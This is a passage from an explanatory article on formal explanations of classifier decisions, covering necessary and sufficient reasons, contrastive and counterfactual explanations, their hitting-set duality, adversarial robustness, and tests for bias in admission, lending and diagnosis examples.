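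For a necessary reason σ and two-valued features, the guarantees are:

| What changes | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|
| some members of σ but not all, and nothing else | it stays the same |
| all members of σ, and nothing else | it changes |
| all members of σ, and other characteristics too | it changes, or it stays the same for a reason that the two instances do not share |

If some members of σ change along with some other characteristics, σ alone does not determine the outcome, and we have to check the other necessary reasons.

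The last row of the table matters more for some necessary reasons than for others. Of the 32 possible applicants to Luna's programme, 16 do not come from a rich hometown and so violate {r}. The classifier rejects 13 of them and admits three, including April. Luna's other necessary reasons have no such exceptions. The clauses e ∨ g, e ∨ w and ¬f ∨ g ∨ w all appear in Δ itself, so the classifier rejects everyone who violates any of them.

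If the class formula implies a necessary reason, violating that reason always changes the decision. If it does not, some instance in the class violates the reason, so some larger change restores the decision. In the example with x, y and z, the class formula implies z but neither x nor y. Flipping z therefore changes the decision whatever else is flipped, while flipping only x and y keeps it positive.

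The distinction matters when giving advice based on these explanations. Darwiche describes a necessary reason as "a property that must be preserved if the decision is to be preserved". This is correct if the rest of the instance stays fixed. Otherwise, it is false for {r}, because April gets in without it. Darwiche and Ji use the safer wording that a necessary reason is essential for sustaining a congruent decision, meaning one that the instances' shared characteristics still guarantee.

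The guarantee is also weaker when features have more than two values, because there may be several ways to change a characteristic, and some may not change the decision. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) therefore defines a necessary reason as a minimal property of the instance that flips the decision "if violated appropriately".

### How the term changed meaning

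Readers who go from the 2022 paper back to Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper will find the phrase "necessary reason" there as well, with a different meaning. The older paper has three related definitions:

- A characteristic is *necessary* for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason.
- The *necessary property* of a decision is the set of all its necessary characteristics.
- The necessary property is called *the necessary reason* if it is also the only sufficient reason.

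Under these definitions, a decision has at most one necessary reason and may have none. In Luna's case, r is the only characteristic that appears in all four sufficient reasons, so her necessary property is {r}. But coming from a rich hometown does not guarantee admission, so {r} is not a sufficient reason. Her admission therefore has no necessary reason in the 2020 sense, though it has four in the current sense.

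The meaning of "property" has changed along with it. Darwiche and Hirth use the word for a term, whose members are joined with "and", while Ji and Darwiche use it for a clause in their recent definition.

To compare the two vocabularies, we can add Robin, another applicant from Darwiche and Hirth's case study. Robin has the same characteristics as Luna but is applying for the first time. The last row shows Luna without the rich hometown, in which case the classifier would reject her.

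| Applicant | Necessary property (2020) | The necessary reason (2020) | Necessary reasons (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | {r} | none | {r}, {e, g}, {e, w}, {¬f, g, w} |
| Robin | empty | none | {e, g}, {e, r}, {e, w}, {f, r}, {g, w} |
| April | {e, f} | none | {e}, {f}, {g, w} |
| Luna without the rich hometown | {¬f, ¬r} | {¬f, ¬r} | {¬f}, {¬r} |

In every row, and in general, the members of the necessary property are the characteristics that now form one-element necessary reasons. The complete reason is the disjunction of the sufficient reasons, so it implies a single characteristic exactly when every sufficient reason contains that characteristic. Such a characteristic is a one-element clause, and it is prime because the instance satisfies the complete reason, which therefore cannot be always false. Darwiche and Hirth had already proved that a characteristic is necessary if and only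 if the complete reason implies it. The 2022 definition added the clauses with more than one member.

The bottom row shows how the earlier notion of "the necessary reason" translates into the current vocabulary. The necessary reason exists only when the complete reason is a single term, here ¬f ∧ ¬r. This one reason is now described as two, {¬f} and {¬r}, and changing either characteristic would get her admitted. Changing both would too, although the definition of a necessary reason does not guarantee that.

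Robin's row best supports the newer definition. Her sufficient reasons have no characteristic in common, so under the 2020 definitions nothing is necessary for her admission. Yet she would not be admitted if she lacked both good grades and work experience, and the same is true of four other pairs of her characteristics. The 2020 definitions exclude all five pairs because they cover only single characteristics.

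The 2020 paper states that the decision changes if another instance disagrees with the original "on only one characteristic necessary for" the decision. Read literally, this allows the instances to differ on unnecessary characteristics too, which makes the claim false. For example, April differs from Luna on r, which is necessary for Luna's admission, and on ¬f, which is not, but the classifier admits both. The proof works only if the necessary characteristic is the sole difference between the instances, so we should read the proposition that way. It is then the one-element case of the guarantee for necessary reasons.

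The older idea is still used under the name "necessary feature". Huang and colleagues call a feature necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation (their name for a sufficient reason). They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together fail to guarantee the prediction. This is the third condition in the proof above, for a set σ with one member. When features have two values, we can test whether a feature is necessary by flipping it and running the classifier once more.

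*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) uses the same definition and shows that necessary features can be detected efficiently even in neural networks. So the older notion has a practical advantage, despite what it leaves out.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, include necessary features among the queries that their language for questioning classifiers can express. In their example all four features have the value 1, and the sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}. They conclude that x₁ is a necessary feature, and they call x₂ "relevant", which means that it appears in at least one sufficient reason. The complete reason is

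x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄)

so in Darwiche and Ji's sense the necessary reasons are {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}. Changing x₂ alone leaves the decision as it was, but the two pairs show that changing x₂ together with just one of x₃ and x₄ reverses it. The labels "necessary" and "relevant" do not convey this.

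## How do necessary reasons relate to abductive, contrastive and counterfactual explanations?

In 2022, Darwiche and Ji introduced the term "necessary reason" for sets that Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues had already defined as contrastive explanations in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020). Two research groups developed much of this theory in parallel, one around Adnan Darwiche in Los Angeles and the other around Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev in Europe and Australia. They mostly kept their own vocabularies, so anyone who reads papers from both has to translate between them.

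The notion of sufficiency came first, in 2018, when Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced PI-explanations (PI for "prime implicant") for Bayesian network classifiers. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) points out that the 2018 paper also introduced the MC-explanation, which contains as few features as possible and only features with the same value. Luna's {e, ¬f, r} is a PI-explanation but not an MC-explanation, because it mixes "yes" and "no" values. Only the PI-explanation became standard. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva studied it in 2019 as an "abductive explanation", and Darwiche and Hirth called it a "sufficient reason" in 2020.

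Abduction means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Some researchers have disputed whether the word fits here, and Létoffé and colleagues answer them by writing out the correspondence. A solution to an abduction problem is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a background theory and implies the observation. For Luna, the theory is the classifier, the observation is that it admits her, and each hypothesis fixes one feature to the value she has. Luna satisfies all the hypotheses, so any set of them is consistent, and a solution only has to guarantee admission.

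The word "contrastive" comes from work on how people explain things to each other. Ignatiev and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation therefore lists features that would have to change for the classifier to decide differently.

| What it is | Darwiche's group | Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's group |
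|---|---|---|
| a minimal set of characteristics that guarantees the decision | PI-explanation (2018), sufficient reason (2020) | abductive explanation or AXp (2019) |
| a minimal set of characteristics that cannot all change without losing the guarantee | necessary reason (2022) | contrastive explanation or CXp (2020) |
| the weakest condition on the instance's own characteristics that guarantees the decision | complete reason (2020) | no standard term |

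Papers differ in how they use the word "necessary". In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) introduce abductive explanations by asking which features are "necessary to guarantee the result". Darwiche and Ji would call the answer a sufficient reason.

### The formal definitions

Let F be the set of all features, v the instance we want to explain, and κ(x) the class that the classifier gives to an instance x. Suppose κ(v) = c. The definitions use sets of features instead of sets of characteristics, but this makes no difference once v is fixed.

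A set X of features is a *weak abductive explanation* if fixing those features guarantees the class:

for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A set Y of features is a *weak contrastive explanation* if freeing those features allows a different class:

for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls a set of features a "weak" abductive or contrastive explanation if it meets the condition for that kind of explanation, even if it contains more features than it needs. The set is an abductive or contrastive explanation in the full sense if it contains no smaller weak explanation of the same kind.

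Y is a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside Y are not a weak abductive explanation, meaning that the remaining characteristics do not guarantee the decision. We used this same condition earlier to characterise necessary reasons, which is why contrastive explanations and necessary reasons coincide.

Luna's five characteristics have 32 subsets. Nine of these subsets guarantee her admission, so they are weak abductive explanations, and four of the nine are minimal. The other 23 do not guarantee it, so the complement of each is a weak contrastive explanation. Four of these complements are minimal, and they are her necessary reasons.

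Adding features to a weak explanation of either kind gives another weak explanation, so we can find a minimal one by starting with a weak explanation and trying to remove its features one at a time. This property also makes the next result easy to prove.

### Each list determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues showed that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its necessary reasons, and vice versa.

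Suppose a set of characteristics X guarantees the decision but shares none with some necessary reason Y. The characteristics outside Y include all of X, so they guarantee the decision too. But the characteristics outside a necessary reason do not guarantee the decision, so no such X exists. Every set that guarantees the decision must therefore share at least one characteristic with every necessary reason.

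Now suppose that X does not guarantee the decision. Then the characteristics outside X form a weak contrastive explanation, which contains a necessary reason that X does not hit. So the sets that guarantee the decision are exactly those that hit every necessary reason. The minimal sets of each kind are therefore the same, so sufficient reasons are minimal hitting sets of necessary reasons.

The other direction is similar. Y is not a weak contrastive explanation exactly when the characteristics outside Y guarantee the decision. This happens exactly when they contain a sufficient reason, which then has no characteristic in common with Y. The weak contrastive explanations are therefore the sets that hit every sufficient reason, and the minimal ones are the necessary reasons.

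This proof works for any number of feature values and classes, but it requires "contrastive" to mean a change to any class other than the current one. The duality does not hold between abductive explanations and contrastive explanations that require a change to one chosen class.

We can check the result on Luna. Each cell in this table shows what a sufficient reason (row) shares with a necessary reason (column):

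| | {r} | {e, g} | {e, w} | {¬f, g, w} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {e, g, r} | r | e, g | e | g |
| {e, r, w} | r | e | e, w | w |
| {e, ¬f, r} | r | e | e | ¬f |
| {g, r, w} | r | g | w | g, w |

No cell is empty, so every set in one list hits every set in the other. The table also shows that the sets are minimal. In the top row, for example, {e, g, r} needs r to hit {r}, e to hit {e, w}, and g to hit {¬f, g, w}.

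We can reconstruct the sufficient reasons from the necessary reasons alone by finding the minimal hitting sets of the necessary reasons. Any hitting set must contain r. If it also contains e, it hits {e, g} and {e, w}, and adding ¬f, g or w completes it. This gives {e, ¬f, r}, {e, g, r} and {e, r, w}. If it does not contain e, it must contain both g and w, which gives {g, r, w}.

In the other direction, r alone hits all four sufficient reasons, so {r} is a necessary reason. A minimal hitting set without r must hit {e, g}, {e, w}, {e, ¬f} and {g, w}. If it contains e, it also needs either g or w, and otherwise it needs ¬f, g and w. This gives Luna's other three necessary reasons, {e, g}, {e, w} and {¬f, g, w}.

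The duality also implies, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) records, that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some necessary reason. This is because a minimal hitting set contains only elements of the sets it hits, since any other element could be removed. We can therefore use the full list of either kind of reason to find which features played no part in a decision.

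The lists can have very different lengths, however. Cuartas Granada and colleagues show this with finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. Each position in the word acts as a feature. In one of their examples, the automaton reads words of 26 letters and accepts a word if its first two letters are "ab", or its next two are "cd", and so on up to "yz" in the last two positions. It rejects the alphabet in capitals. This rejection has 13 contrastive explanations, one for each pair of positions. An abductive explanation has to fix one position in every pair, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 of them. The automaton accepts the alphabet in lower case, and that decision has 13 abductive explanations and 8,192 contrastive ones.

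Ignatiev and colleagues did not find differences this large when they listed all the explanations for boosted-tree classifiers on six datasets. The averages ranged from 1.8 abductive and 2.0 contrastive explanations per decision on a lending dataset to 59.2 and 66.8 on a German credit dataset. Contrastive explanations were slightly more numerous on all six datasets, but they tended to be smaller, and many contained only one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer them for this reason. These are averages over fairly small models, so the two counts may still differ much more for individual decisions.

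### Where the duality comes from

Ignatiev and colleagues' proof is one line long because it relies on a theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1987 paper *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. Reiter studied faulty devices, such as a circuit whose output contradicts its description if we assume that every component works. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the output. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the output. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, which makes sense because a diagnosis must include at least one component from each conflict.

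In Luna's case, a report that the classifier rejected an applicant with her characteristics would have to be wrong about something. If we trust what it says about the decision, it must be wrong about at least one characteristic. The set {e, g, r} is a minimal conflict, because the classifier rejects no applicant with these three characteristics. The set {e, g} is a diagnosis, because the rejection makes sense if the report is wrong about both the exam and the grades. Conflicts thus correspond to sufficient reasons, and diagnoses to necessary reasons.

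We can also get the duality from the complete reason. It is a monotone formula, and its CNF has one clause for each necessary reason. Multiplying out the CNF gives a term for each way of choosing one literal from every clause, so each term hits all the clauses. After we delete the redundant terms, only the minimal hitting sets remain, and these are the prime implicants. Darwiche and Ji therefore describe the match between necessary reasons and contrastive explanations as "perhaps not too surprising".

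In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva described an older duality with a similar name. It relates global explanations, which apply to every instance in a class, to counterexamples, which guarantee a different class. In Luna's programme, e ∧ f ∧ g guarantees admission and ¬f ∧ ¬r guarantees rejection. These conflict on f, and any such pair must conflict on some feature, since otherwise an applicant could satisfy both. The 2019 result concerns the prime implicants of Δ and ¬Δ for the whole classifier, while the 2020 result concerns subsets of one instance.

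### What the complete reason adds

If hitting sets let us turn one list into the other, it is fair to ask why we need the complete reason at all. One answer is that it can be much shorter than both lists. Take a classifier with 80 yes-or-no features and the class formula

((x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ … ∧ (x₂₀ ∨ y₂₀)) ∧ ((z₁ ∧ u₁) ∨ … ∨ (z₂₀ ∧ u₂₀))

and an instance in which all 80 are true. The formula uses only the instance's own characteristics, so it is also the complete reason. It has 20 short necessary reasons from the left half and 2²⁰ long ones from the right half, because a clause that follows from the right half has to include zᵢ or uᵢ for every i. A sufficient reason combines one of 2²⁰ choices on the left with one of 20 pairs on the right, so there are almost 21 million of them. Both lists are far too long to read, but the formula fits on one line.

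The complete reason also helps with changes that go beyond a single necessary reason. By definition, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features in the set alters the decision. Darwiche and Ji's notion of congruence also covers cases like April's, in which the decision stays the same but for a different reason.

Computing the complete reason requires a class formula in a suitable form, which for some models would be too large to build. Abductive and contrastive explanations are easier to use with these models because their definitions require only a reasoning program that can tell whether a given set of features guarantees the decision.

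### The nearest instance with a different decision

"Counterfactual explanation" has several meanings, and Darwiche and Ji warn that these are not always compatible. They compare necessary reasons with a definition that Audemard, Koriche and Marquis formalised in 2020. Under this definition, a counterfactual explanation of a decision is an instance in a different class that is as close as possible to the original in Hamming distance, the number of features on which two instances differ.

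If all features have two values, these nearest instances correspond one-to-one to the shortest necessary reasons. Suppose a nearest instance with a different decision differs from the original on a set γ of features. Flipping γ changes the decision, so γ contains a necessary reason. Flipping any necessary reason also changes the decision, so one with fewer features than γ would give a closer instance. Therefore γ is itself a necessary reason, and none is shorter. Conversely, flipping a shortest necessary reason gives a nearest instance.

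Luna's shortest necessary reason is {r}, so her only counterfactual explanation in this sense is an applicant who is just like her but does not come from a rich hometown. The applicants we get by violating her other necessary reasons are at distances of two, two and three, so the definition excludes them.

This can leave out what a person most needs to know. Suppose the classifier rejects an applicant who failed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades, comes from a rich hometown and has no work experience. The complete reason is ¬e ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬w), so the necessary reasons are {¬e} and {¬g, ¬w}. The nearest admitted applicant differs only in having passed the exam. But someone who cannot retake the exam would rather hear that getting both good grades and work experience would also change the decision. Counting features treats every change as equally difficult, which is rarely true in practice.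 A full list of necessary reasons at least lets the applicant choose which changes to make.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer. Adversarial examples and contrastive explanations share much the same underlying mathematics, although researchers usually study the former as a weakness of the model, while the latter are meant to help people understand it. Létoffé and colleagues note that every weak contrastive explanation corresponds to an adversarial example if we measure an alteration by the number of features it changes. The examples that change the fewest features correspond to the shortest necessary reasons.

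The length k of the shortest necessary reason therefore measures how robust a decision is. Changing fewer than k features cannot alter the decision. The robustness of Luna's admission is as low as possible, because k = 1.

Necessary reasons correspond only partly to adversarial examples. Many studies of adversarial examples limit how far each feature may move, for instance by letting every pixel in an image become only slightly brighter or darker. Necessary reasons don't account for the size of a change, so turning one pixel from black to white counts as a single change. An adversarial example is also normally supposed to make the classifier err. Rejecting Luna because of a different hometown may be unfair, but it follows the admission formula.

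Ignatiev and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from fakes made by a generative network, and it classified 80% of the test images correctly. For a real image of a 6, they then looked for contrastive explanations with only one pixel, where changing that pixel to a suitable value is enough to make the model classify the image as fake. They found many, including pixels at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The generative network tends to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, which real images seldom have, and the classifier had learned to rely on them. The contrastive explanations showed how to fool the classifier and helped the researchers work out what it had learned.

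### Counterfactuals with a guarantee

Even with two-valued features, a necessary reason by itself guarantees a different decision for only one altered instance, the one in which all other features stay the same. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, look for explanations that guarantee more.

The paper starts with the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. For a classifier, the worlds are instances and closeness is Hamming distance. The paper defines a closest-world counterfactual explanation as the descriptions of all the nearest instances with a different decision, joined with "or". For example, the classifier rejects Luna without the rich hometown. The two admitted applicants nearest to her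 are one who is applying for the first time (f) and one who comes from a rich hometown (r), so the explanation reduces to f ∨ r.

The difficulty is that there may be a huge number of nearest instances. The paper therefore proposes *conjunctive counterfactual explanations*, which have three parts:

- a set γ of features to change
- a witness y, which is an instance that differs from the original only on γ and gets a different decision
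- a support δ, which is a set of features outside γ that keep their original values

Every instance with the witness's values on γ and the original values on δ must get a different decision, whatever values the remaining features have. The explanation is minimal if no smaller γ would work.

The minimal sets γ are exactly the contrastive explanations, so this does not produce any new sets of features to change. If we put every feature outside γ into the support, the only instance left is the witness, so any contrastive explanation meets the requirement. Conversely, if γ meets the requirement, the witness shows that γ is at least a weak contrastive explanation. The support is new, and it can be much smaller than the set of all other features.

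To find a support, we compute a sufficient reason for the witness's decision and remove γ from it. This works because any such sufficient reason contains all of γ. If one left out a member of γ, we could restore that member's original value without changing the witness's decision. Changing only part of γ in the original instance would then be enough to produce the new decision, which is impossible because γ is minimal.

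For Luna, the method gives the following results:

| Necessary reason | Sufficient reason for the rejection after violating it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| {r} | {¬f, ¬r} | {¬f} |
| {e, g} | {¬e, ¬g} | empty |
| {e, w} | {¬e, ¬w} | empty |
| {¬f, g, w} | {f, ¬g, ¬w} | empty |

The support in the top row shows why April gets in. The guarantee of rejection covers only people who have applied before, and April is applying for the first time. The other three rows need no support because their necessary reasons have no exceptions. Advice based on a necessary reason is better when it includes the support.

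The experiments covered 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using boosted trees and small neural networks. For the boosted trees, an explanation took 2.1 seconds on average and changed 2.0 features, with 8.2 more in the support. On average, 58% of the features were free to take any value. The results were weaker for the neural networks, where only 17% of the features were free and 22% of the explanations covered nothing beyond the witness. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between classes raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of explanations covering only the witness to 12%.

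Listing all the nearest instances, which was tested only on the boosted trees, was much slower. It did not finish within five minutes for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. When it did finish, the median number of nearest instances was 19, but one prediction had 17,697.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also compared their method with three established programs that return a single counterfactual instance. The closest competitor was DiCE, which changed 2.3 features on average for the boosted trees and was about four times faster than their method. DiCE changed fewer features in 13% of cases, which is possible because their method stops at the first necessary reason it finds, and that reason may not be the shortest.

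## What can necessary reasons show about bias in a decision?

If Luna had come from a different hometown and nothing else about her had changed, the classifier would have rejected her. Many people would object to an admission policy that works this way, and necessary reasons can help detect it.

Darwiche and Hirth start from a list of protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, that should not influence the decision. A decision is *biased* if changing one or more protected features, and nothing else, can change it. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Bias can work for or against someone. It works in Luna's favour if hometown is protected.

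### Testing a single decision

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If some sufficient reason contains no protected feature, its characteristics guarantee the decision however the protected features change. If every sufficient reason contains one, the unprotected characteristics alone do not guarantee the decision, so some instance that differs from the original only on protected features gets a different decision.

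This test covers every sufficient reason, and there may be millions. Necessary reasons give a simpler test: a decision is biased exactly when at least one of its necessary reasons contains only protected features. Darwiche and Hirth's paper predates the current notion of a necessary reason and does not include this simpler test, but we can derive it from the definitions. As before, we assume that features have two values. If a necessary reason contains only protected features, changing all of them changes the decision without altering any unprotected feature, so the decision is biased. Conversely, if changing some protected features changes the decision, the changed characteristics contain a necessary reason, which therefore contains only protected features.

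A necessary reason of this kind also shows which protected features have to change together to reverse the decision, while the test with sufficient reasons only shows whether the decision is biased.

If the class formula is a CNF, we can run the test without listing any reasons. We get the complete reason by deleting from each clause the literals that the instance lacks, so the decision is biased exactly when some clause is true of the instance only because of protected characteristics. In the table we used to confirm Luna's admission, the row for f ∨ r lists only r, so if hometown is protected, this row alone shows that her admission is biased.

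Darwiche and Hirth's procedure replaces every unprotected literal in the complete reason with "true". The decision is biased unless the resulting formula is always true. In a CNF, this replacement removes every clause that has an unprotected literal, so the procedure is equivalent to checking whether any clause has only protected literals.

### Bob's admission

One of Darwiche and Hirth's examples is a classifier with the class formula

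g ∧ (e ∨ m ∨ r)

It admits applicants who have good grades and who also passed the exam, are male (m) or come from a rich hometown. Gender and hometown are protected. The example has four applicants who matter here:

| Applicant | Decision | Necessary reasons | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: g, ¬e, m, r | admitted | {g}, {m, r} | yes |
| Lisa: g, e, ¬m, r | admitted | {g}, {e, r} | no |
| Heather: g, ¬e, ¬m, r | admitted | {g}, {r} | yes |
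| Nancy: g, ¬e, ¬m, ¬r | rejected | {¬e}, {¬m}, {¬r} | yes |

Bob failed the exam, so the complete reason for his admission is g ∧ (m ∨ r). The necessary reason {m, r} contains only protected features, so the decision is biased. Changing both features turns Bob into Nancy, whom the classifier rejects.

Changing only Bob's gender or only his hometown would not affect the decision. An auditor who tried one protected feature at a time would therefore find no bias in his admission. The decision would also count as unbiased if only one of the two features were protected.

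However, Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* that testing one feature at a time is enough for a whole classifier. If we turn Bob into Nancy one feature at a time, the decision has to change at one of the steps. Changing his gender gives Heather, who is still admitted, so the decision must change between Heather and Nancy, who differ only in their hometowns.

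### How an unbiased decision can reveal a biased classifier

Lisa's admission is unbiased because neither of her necessary reasons contains only protected features. She has good grades and passed the exam, and the classifier admits everyone for whom both are true. But the r in {e, r} proves that the classifier is biased.

Suppose Lisa had failed the exam. This changes only part of {e, r}, so the classifier still admits her, and she now has the same characteristics as Heather. If we also change her hometown, we violate the whole necessary reason, so the classifier rejects her, and she now has the same characteristics as Nancy. The classifier therefore admits Heather and rejects Nancy, although they differ only in hometown, a protected feature.

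The same steps work for any necessary reason that contains a protected feature. Changing all the other features in the reason leaves the decision unchanged, and then changing the protected one reverses it. A classifier is therefore biased if a protected feature appears in any necessary reason for any of its decisions. Darwiche and Hirth prove the corresponding result for sufficient reasons. The two results agree because the same features appear in both kinds of reason, but a necessary reason directly gives a pair of instances that demonstrates the bias.

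If no protected feature appears in a decision's necessary reasons, we learn nothing about the classifier's other decisions. For example, the classifier rejects a man with poor grades who passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, and the only necessary reason is {¬g}. Someone who saw only this decision would have no evidence of bias.

Darwiche and Hirth also define a kind of statement that expresses what we found about Lisa: the classifier would admit her *even if* she had failed the exam, *because* she has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. To check such a statement, we make the change that follows "even if" and compute the complete reason for the new decision. The statement is true if that reason is exactly the term that follows "because". For Lisa, the complete reason is g ∧ r, so the statement is true.

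Sometimes no statement of this form is available. In the other programme, the classifier would still admit Luna if she had poor grades, but the complete reason would be e ∧ r ∧ (¬f ∨ w). This is not a single term, so the statement's "because" clause cannot be filled in.

### The admission case study

Darwiche and Hirth applied their tests to three applicants to Luna's programme, with hometown as the only protected feature. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, uses two of them to explain the difference between a biased decision and a biased classifier. The table adds the necessary reasons:

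| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Of these, with hometown | Necessary reasons with hometown | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 4 | 4 | {r} | yes |
| Robin | 5 | 3 | {e, r}, {f, r} | no |
| April | 2 | 0 | none | no |

The decision about Robin is unbiased, but it shows that the classifier is biased. Her necessary reason is {f, r}. If we change f, Robin has exactly Luna's characteristics, and the classifier still admits her. If we then change r, it rejects her.

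April's case shows why we need to remove redundant parts of the complete reason before drawing conclusions about the classifier. Hometown appears in the circuit that Darwiche and Hirth computed for her complete reason, but the circuit is equivalent to e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), which does not depend on hometown. A protected feature is evidence of a biased classifier only if it appears in a necessary or sufficient reason, and none of April's reasons contains a protected feature.

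Darwiche and Marquis also describe all the biased admissions at once. Deleting both r and ¬r from Δ leaves e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), which is true of the applicants who get in whatever their hometown. Six of the 12 successful applicants satisfy this formula. The other six all come from a rich hometown and would be rejected if they didn't. Two of these six failed the exam but have good grades and work experience.

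For each of these six, the classifier rejects a counterpart who differs only in hometown. Six of the 20 rejections are therefore also biased, for a total of 12 biased decisions out of 32.

### When a protected feature is only one of the reasons

The definition of a biased decision may seem too lenient. Ignatiev and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses loans to all unemployed people and all women. When it refuses an unemployed woman, the bank can argue that it would have refused an unemployed man too. She can reply that being a woman was enough for a refusal, whether or not she had a job.

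They propose two standards for such cases. A decision is *existentially fair* if at least one of its sufficient reasons contains no protected feature, and *universally fair* if none of them contains one. In terms of necessary reasons, existential fairness means that no necessary reason consists entirely of protected features, and universal fairness means that no necessary reason contains any. The woman's only necessary reason is {unemployed, woman}, so the refusal is existentially fair but not universally fair.

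A decision is existentially fair exactly when it is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. The bank is right that changing the applicant's gender would not have changed this decision, but her complaint is still good evidence against the classifier, which would refuse an employed woman and accept an employed man. The choice between existential and universal fairness matters only when judging individual decisions. If every decision is existentially fair, the classifier is unbiased, so no protected feature can appear in any reason and every decision is also universally fair.

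### Features that stand in for protected ones

Developers can make every decision pass these tests by removing the protected features from the classifier. Suppose gender is the only protected feature, and Bob's programme stops using it and adopts the formula g ∧ (e ∨ r). No decision can then count as biased under these tests. But if almost all applicants from rich hometowns are men, hometown acts as a proxy for gender, and the applicants who can make up for a failed exam are still mostly men.

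Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, discusses this problem in lending, where ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information as a protected feature. The class formula cannot reveal such proxies because it contains no information about who applies. Sharma's test uses population data to find feature values at which a group is heavily overrepresented relative to the whole population. The test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal group membership only in combination.

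One response is to add known proxies to the list of protected features, and Darwiche and Hirth already give ZIP code as an example of a protected feature. Necessary reasons do not depend on which features are protected, so we can compute them once and check them again whenever the protected features change. If auditors decided that exam results and work experience also stand in for family wealth, Luna's necessary reason {e, w} would be enough for her admission to count as biased.

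It is less clear which other features to protect. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma notes that lenders have generally agreed to accept them. Protecting every feature that correlates with group membership could leave a classifier with very few features to use.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI*, describe a proxy made of two features. They trained a small neural network on a simplified version of the German credit dataset, and it classified a man named Yahya as a good risk. One sufficient reason for the decision consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his wish to buy a car and the fact that he is single. It does not include gender, so the decision passes Darwiche and Hirth's test. However, the dataset contains no single women who wanted a loan for a car, so in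 practice this reason applies only to men.

Sonna and Grastien conclude that the decision about Yahya is biased through a proxy, but they judge that the classifier treated him fairly because it gives the same result to women with matching characteristics. Their example only partly supports the finding of bias, because their definition requires all of a person's sufficient reasons to be biased and they give only one of Yahya's. The absence of single women is also just a pattern in one dataset, since single women do borrow money to buy cars.

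Their more general result is harder to dismiss. If a man's other characteristics determine his gender, changing only his gender produces a person who cannot exist. We can reverse an unbiased classifier's decision about this impossible person. The decision about the man is then biased by definition, although the classifier treats every real person as before.

In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, Cooper and Bousdira (2026) give an example in which impossible combinations of features hide bias instead. A company denies a bonus to all women, and only women can take three months of parental leave. For a woman who has taken this leave, no possible employee differs from her only in gender, so no comparison can show that the decision was biased. Her leave also guarantees the refusal, which gives an explanation that doesn't mention gender. Cooper and Bousdira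 reject that explanation because "she is a woman" applies to everyone who has taken the leave and to other employees as well, and they count the decision as unfair.

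## What changes when features or classes have more than two values?

So far we have mostly assumed that every feature has two values, which leaves only one way to change a characteristic. Many features have more. Blood type has four, and a numeric feature such as age has infinitely many. The definition of a necessary reason stays the same for these features, but the guarantee is weaker, as mentioned earlier.

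### Lara's diagnosis

In his tutorial, Darwiche illustrates this with a decision tree that answers "yes" or "no" about a disease. Its features are diabetes, weight (under, normal or over) and blood type. Patients without diabetes always get a "no". For patients with diabetes, the answers are:

| | Type A | Type B | Type AB | Type O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| underweight | yes | yes | yes | no |
| normal weight | yes | yes | no | no |
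| overweight | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, so the answer for her is "yes". The complete reason is

diabetes ∧ (overweight ∨ type A)

and her necessary reasons are {diabetes} and {overweight, type A}. There is only one way to violate {diabetes}, and it changes the answer to "no". There are six ways to violate {overweight, type A}, because two other weights can combine with three other blood types. Three of them change the answer: underweight with type O, normal weight with type AB, and normal weight with type O. The other three do not: underweight with type B, underweight with type AB, and normal weight with type B.

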